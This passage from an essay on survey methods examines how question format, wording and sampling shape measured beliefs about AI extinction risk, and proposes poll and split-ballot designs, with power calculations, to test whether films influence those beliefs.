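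The follow-up both switched to "1 in X" and added examples, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the difference. Both of the lower medians are slightly below the probability of the least likely example, a newborn becoming president, as if many people had decided that extinction was less likely than that and picked a somewhat larger X. To separate these effects, researchers could randomly assign people to four versions of the question, using percentages or "1 in X", each with or without examples. The version with percentages and examples would have to give the chance of dying from lightning as about 0.0003%.

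The comparison also does not show which answers are closer to what people believe. Many of the graduates may have thought "possible, but very unlikely" and looked for a number that sounded right. On a percentage scale, a small number is 1% or 2%, but in "1 in X" form a small chance might be one in millions. Specialists and superforecasters, who are more used to probabilities, might be less affected by the format, but the institute did not test them in both formats.

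The response format also determines whether a film seems to change viewers' estimates. Suppose a film doubles the odds that viewers give to extinction caused by AI. Someone who started at 2% would move to about 3.9%, and someone who started at 1 in 30 million would move to 1 in 15 million. On a percentage scale, the first change is nearly 2 points and the second is too small to see. Researchers should compare ratios as well as percentage points, and use the same format before and after the film.

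People who answer 50% may mean "I don't know", and this can raise the average. If 80 out of 100 people put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 2%, and the other 20 write 50% because they have no idea, the average is 11.6%. The median, which is the middle answer when all are put in order, is still 2%.

According to Kestin and Soares, the median estimate of existential risk at the Harvard event described earlier rose from exactly 50% beforehand to 70% afterwards. Some of those who started at 50% may have thought the chances were even, while others may have had no view and formed their first one at the event.

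*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of AI researchers and the public, tried to prevent this confusion by telling respondents that 50% means an event is as likely to happen as not. Instructions may not be enough for someone who has no estimate to give. A "not sure" option helps more directly. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that the percentage of respondents who choose it reaches the high teens or low twenties on some questions about AI. Researchers could also ask everyone who answers 50% whether they meant an even chance or had no idea.

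### AI researchers and the wording of the question

Experts' answers depend on the wording too. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023, all of whom had published at leading AI venues. They randomly gave respondents different versions of many questions, so they could measure the effect of wording directly.

The clearest effect was on predicted dates. Half the respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone by certain years, and half gave the year by which it would have a certain probability of doing so. Both versions measure the same belief, but the answers differed. For machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, the combined answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years when respondents gave probabilities and within 17 years when they gave dates. *When Will AI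 Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reports an earlier round of the survey, found the same kind of disagreement on all its prediction questions and dealt with it by averaging the two versions.

Changing "tasks" to "occupations" made an even larger difference. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but the date they gave for the same chance of automating every occupation was 2116. Grace and colleagues found the gap surprising because an occupation seems to be little more than a set of tasks. Wording may not explain the whole gap, since people answering about occupations had first considered specific jobs such as surgeon and truck driver.

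Answers to the questions about catastrophe varied less. Depending on the version, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), the 38% comes from a question about outcomes that are "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Researchers had to answer that question as if AI had already surpassed people at all tasks, so their answers don't reflect any doubt about whether it will.

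Respondents also had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. Someone with no strong view might start with 20% for each and adjust, and could end up giving "extremely bad" a higher probability than if asked about it separately. Under support theory, naming that outcome could also raise its judged probability, but the list names the four better outcomes too.

The choice of average matters as well. Kestin and Soares report that one of the survey's extinction questions had a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. A minority of very high answers can produce such a gap. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists published estimates by well-known figures, from under 0.01% (Yann LeCun) to 99.9% (Roman Yampolskiy), and notes that these people do not all define "doom" the same way. It also gives a mean of 14.4% for extinction within 100 years.

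Who answers a survey can matter more than how the risk is framed. In a forecasting survey described in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, three-quarters of respondents gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, about twice the share among the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues. Epoch AI says such views are common among people who work on AI safety. People who choose to take an AI forecasting survey differ from AI researchers in general, just as people who buy tickets for a climate film differ from the public.

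More recent surveys follow the same people over time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) repeated a question asked nine months earlier about how much AI would affect society by 2040. The scale ranks technologies by importance, with credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Experts' average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, while the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

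This survey has much of what a study of films would need, including a date, a defined scale and earlier answers from the same people. But a technology can reach level 10 by curing every disease or by killing everyone, so the answers can't be used as estimates of the probability of catastrophe.

The institute also had to correct how it reported one result from this panel. It had asked experts what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched reality, and the average answer was 23%. Its report at first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, and *Introducing LEAP* (2025) includes a comment describing the correction. An expert who is sure progress will be slow, but thinks 23% of the panel will choose the rapid scenario, would answer 23% while giving rapid progress no chance.

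### How far one film can move a national poll

Even a film that clearly affects its viewers can be hard to detect in a national poll. Suppose 20% of adults see a film about AI, and the share of those viewers who are concerned about extinction rises by 5 percentage points. If nobody else changes their mind, the national figure rises by

0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 0 = 1 percentage point

A poll of 1,000 randomly chosen people has a margin of error of about 3 points when opinion is evenly divided:

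1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.031

The margin of error for a change between two such polls is larger, about 4.4 points, because both contain random error. The film would have to move the figure among its viewers by 22 points to change the national figure by that much. Pollsters would need about 39,200 people in each poll to have an 80% chance of detecting the 1-point change, and they would still have to rule out other causes.

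Publicity could make the change larger or reverse it, because it may also affect people who never watch, as with *The Day After*. If arguments about the film raise concern among non-viewers by 2 points, the national figure rises by 0.20 × 5 + 0.80 × 2, or 2.6 points. If the film's critics persuade non-viewers that the idea is silly, lowering their concern by 2 points, the national figure falls by 0.6 points even though the film made viewers more worried, because there are four times as many non-viewers.

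A flat national trend is therefore weak evidence that a film had no effect. A rise of several points soon after a release is more likely to come from chance, news or publicity than from the film's direct effect on its viewers.

### Is concern about AI a product of films?

People who think the public worries too much about AI may blame films for it. The timing of the changes in opinion does not fit this well. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) gives the share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life:

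| 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |

Nearly all the rise came between 2022 and 2023, when *The Terminator* was almost forty years old. For a new film seen by 20% of adults to have caused the 14-point jump by itself, it would have had to raise the share of its viewers who were concerned by 70 points. Grace and colleagues mention the launch of ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety as events of that period, and these are more plausible causes. However, Pew asks about AI in daily life, so its figures may mostly reflect worries about jobs and privacy, which films may influence less than they influence fear of extinction.

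YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Films could explain this difference only if liberals had seen more of them than conservatives since 2023 or reacted to them differently. Politics is a simpler explanation, especially as President Trump has dismissed warnings about existential risk.

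These trends count against films as the main cause of recent changes, but we can infer much less from them about the starting level. Decades of stories about hostile machines may partly explain why over 40% of both groups were already concerned in 2023, and films may also have made people more easily alarmed by the news. Almost every American adult grew up with such stories, so there is no obvious unexposed group for comparison.

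Researchers could still measure the effect of new films. They could record people's beliefs before a release and then give free tickets to a randomly chosen half. Suppose 60% of those offered a ticket see the film, compared with 20% of the others, and that concern ends up 2 points higher in the group with tickets. The tickets persuaded an extra 40% of people to go, so the film raised concern among them by

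2 / 0.40 = 5 percentage points

This method deals with self-selection, but it assumes that the offer affects concern only by getting people to watch. That might not be true if a free ticket also prompts them to read about AI. The method would also need about 9,800 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the 2-point difference if it exists (80% power).

### Do people dismiss the danger as science fiction?

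Trippenbach and colleagues claim the opposite, that killer-robot films have made an AI catastrophe sound absurd. High levels of concern don't refute this, since perhaps 73% of people are concerned now but 85% would be if nobody had ever made a film about hostile machines. To test the claim, researchers need to know how people would have answered if they didn't associate AI catastrophe with fiction, which an ordinary poll can't measure.

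Asking people whether the danger "sounds like science fiction" would not show whether the association with fiction causes disbelief, because someone who already thinks a catastrophe is impossible may use the phrase to express that view. People also have other reasons for discounting warnings. In the *Politico* poll, about half of respondents thought AI leaders who warned of human extinction were sincere, but 26% thought they were trying to make their products seem more powerful or important, as The Express Tribune reports. People who suspect this motive would be sceptical even if they had never seen a film about robots.

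Discounting could also affect people's priorities more than their beliefs. In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but 25% of all voters thought so and didn't rank AI among their two most important issues. That leaves about 2% who did both, so roughly 7% of the voters who thought extinction likely made AI a top issue, compared with 6% of voters as a whole. Rounding makes the 7% imprecise, but believing that humanity will probably die out seems to have had little influence on what people wanted politicians to deal with.

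In Britain too, far fewer adults report AI as a risk (9%) than climate change (58%) or nuclear weapons (42%), according to estimates by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation.

Science fiction may have made extinction by AI seem unreal to the voters, so that they tick "likely" without feeling that anything follows from it. Or they may think that it is far off, that politicians can't prevent it, or that the cost of food is more urgent. Some may have ticked "likely" without much thought. Pollsters could ask those who think extinction likely when they expect it and whether they believe governments could stop it. If most expected it within twenty years and thought it preventable, it would be harder to explain why they give it low priority unless they were in some way dismissing the risk.

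Both claims about films could be true of different people, or even of the same person. A viewer of *The Terminator* might worry more about AI but consider a takeover less likely, much as viewers in Norwich became more worried about climate change but judged themselves less likely to experience it. A single question about concern would detect the increased worry but not the lower probability estimate.

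### A split-ballot experiment

A split-ballot experiment, in which a survey randomly gives respondents different versions of its questions, could test whether thinking about fiction changes people's answers. All respondents would read the same description of an event:

> Before 1 January 2051, an AI system that its operators cannot control causes the deaths of at least one million people within a single year.

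One group would read only the survey question. A second would also read: "Films such as *The Terminator* have often dealt with this kind of event." A third would read the question with a different sentence: "Newspaper articles have often dealt with this kind of event." The newspaper version is necessary because any extra sentence might make the event seem more important. If only the film sentence changed the answers, the association with fiction would be the likely cause.

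Everyone would then answer separate questions on probability, severity and concern. For probability, they would choose from answers shown in both formats, such as "0.1% (1 in 1,000)", with several below 1% and a "not sure" option. These options would influence the answers, but they could not explain a difference between groups because every group would see the same ones. For severity, they would say how many people would probably die if the event happened, from one million up to everyone. For concern, they would say how worried they are about it. The researchers should randomize the order of these questions, since people who have just said they are very worried may feel they ought to give a high probability.

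| If the mention of films ... | Probability | Severity | Concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes the event easier to imagine | Rises | May rise | Rises |
| leads people to dismiss the event | Falls | Little change | Falls |
| works as *The Day After Tomorrow* seems to have done | Falls | Rises | Rises |

The researchers also need to know which films people have seen. Asking just before the experiment would remind all three groups of fiction. Asking just afterwards might get different answers from people who had read the film sentence, because it could help them remember films they had seen. It would be safer to ask a month earlier, in a leisure survey that hides the AI films in a longer list. The researchers could then check whether the sentence has more effect on people who have seen many such films, though that comparison would again involve self-selection.

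The number of people required depends on the size of effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they choose a probability that about half of respondents exceed in a pilot study, and compare the share above it in two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 3 percentage points, at the usual 5% significance level, they need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 / 0.03² ≈ 4,360 people per group

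Detecting a difference of 3 percentage points with three groups would take about 13,080 people, or 4,360 per group. In this calculation, 1.96 sets the risk of mistaking chance for an effect, 0.84 gives 80% power, and 0.5 × 0.5 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer when opinion is evenly split. A 3-point difference is only 0.06 standard deviations, so detecting it takes about eleven times as many people as the 390 per group needed for an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people, split into two groups, could easily miss a difference this small.

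Finding no difference would not prove that films have no influence. Many people may think of *The Terminator* as soon as they read about an AI that nobody can control, so the sentence can't remind them of it. If 70% of the plain group think of a film unprompted, and being reminded changes the answers of 10% of the rest, the groups will differ by only 3 points. The researchers could estimate how many people think of a film unprompted by asking a separate sample to write down the first thing the description brings to mind. Like Hoes and Gilardi's headlines, the sentence is also a much weaker influence than watching a two-hour film.

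A month later, the researchers should ask everyone the same questions again without the extra sentences. If the groups no longer differ, the mention of films affected people's answers in the first survey but probably not their lasting beliefs. If a third of respondents drop out before the follow-up, the researchers will need to start with about 6,540 in each group to have 4,360 left.
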